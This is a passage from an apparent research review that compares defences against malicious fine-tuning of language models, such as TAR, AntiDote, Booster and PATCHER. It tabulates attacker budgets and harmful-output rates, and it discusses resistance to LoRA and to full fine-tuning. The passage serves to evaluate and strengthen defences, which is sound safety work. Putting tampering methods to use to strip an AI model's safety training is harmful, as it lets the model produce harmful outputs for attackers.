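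Compute is the best unit for comparing attacks if it includes failed attempts. Che and colleagues count forward and backward passes, and they found that tampering took fewer of them than the leading methods for finding harmful prompts. Counting only the successful run would understate the compute used in a 40-trial search. Conversely, testing a defence against only one fixed recipe can make it look stronger than it is.

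Five of these studies include TAR, and their results illustrate how much the budget matters. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), one of the five, tests defences against full fine-tuning. The studies used different versions of TAR and different measures of harm, so the only meaningful comparison is between TAR and the undefended model in the same row.

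| Study | Limits on the attacker | Result for TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 16 steps, 128 examples | 1 of 9 fine-tuning attacks gained more than 10 points |
| Rosati and colleagues | About 500 steps, five learning rates | Attack reached its target in 66 to 126 steps at four rates and failed at the lowest; the ordinary Llama model took 10 to 93 |
| Sanyal and colleagues | 20% harmful data | 24–33% harmful outputs across ten models, against 32–44% with ordinary safety training |
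| Hossain and colleagues | 40 trials per attack, at most 10% loss of utility | Worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower, but benchmark accuracy before the attack was 0.18 instead of about 0.45 |
| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* | 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning, 1,000 examples | 80–94% harmful outputs, against 39–59% with ordinary safety training |

### Resistance across update families

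Full fine-tuning can make any edit that LoRA can, so a model with no harmful edit of any form within reach would have no harmful LoRA edit either. But a model that withstands all rank-16 edits may still be vulnerable to edits of higher rank. These defences mostly change the course of training instead of removing harmful edits, so a model that resists full fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to LoRA, which takes a different path through the weights.

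Sanyal and colleagues describe an attacker with no restrictions, including one who uses full fine-tuning, but they train AntiDote against an opponent that can produce only low-rank edits. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* lists AntiDote among the defences designed mainly for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, but does not test it. It does test Vaccine, Booster and TAR on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. After full fine-tuning, all three gave higher rates of harmful output than ordinary safety training. Booster's rates were 43% to 64%, compared with 8% to 14% in Sanyal and colleagues' tests, where it was the strongest rival to AntiDote. The models, data and training lengths also differ, so the change of update family may explain only part of the gap.

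The paper's own defence, PATCHER, simulates long full fine-tuning attacks and reuses each resulting weight change for many defensive steps. Its rates were 18% to 27% on the same three tests. Simulating 300 attack steps protected much better than simulating 50, but simulating more than 300 added little protection. The paper partly explains this with a bound on the error in the defender's training signal. The bound grows with the length of the real attack and with how many steps longer it is than the simulated one. Protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples, and with one different set of attack data the rate on one test rose to 71%.

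Che and colleagues measured how well eleven attacks worked on 65 models. Five attacks used prompts, and six changed weights or hidden states. Three underlying components explained 89% of the variation in the results, so a model's resistance to one attack gives some indication of its resistance to others. But the results of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks differed from those of the other attacks and from each other. On 64 of the 65 models, the more successful of these two worked at least as well as the best prompt attack. A developer who tests only one of the two could miss the more dangerous attack.
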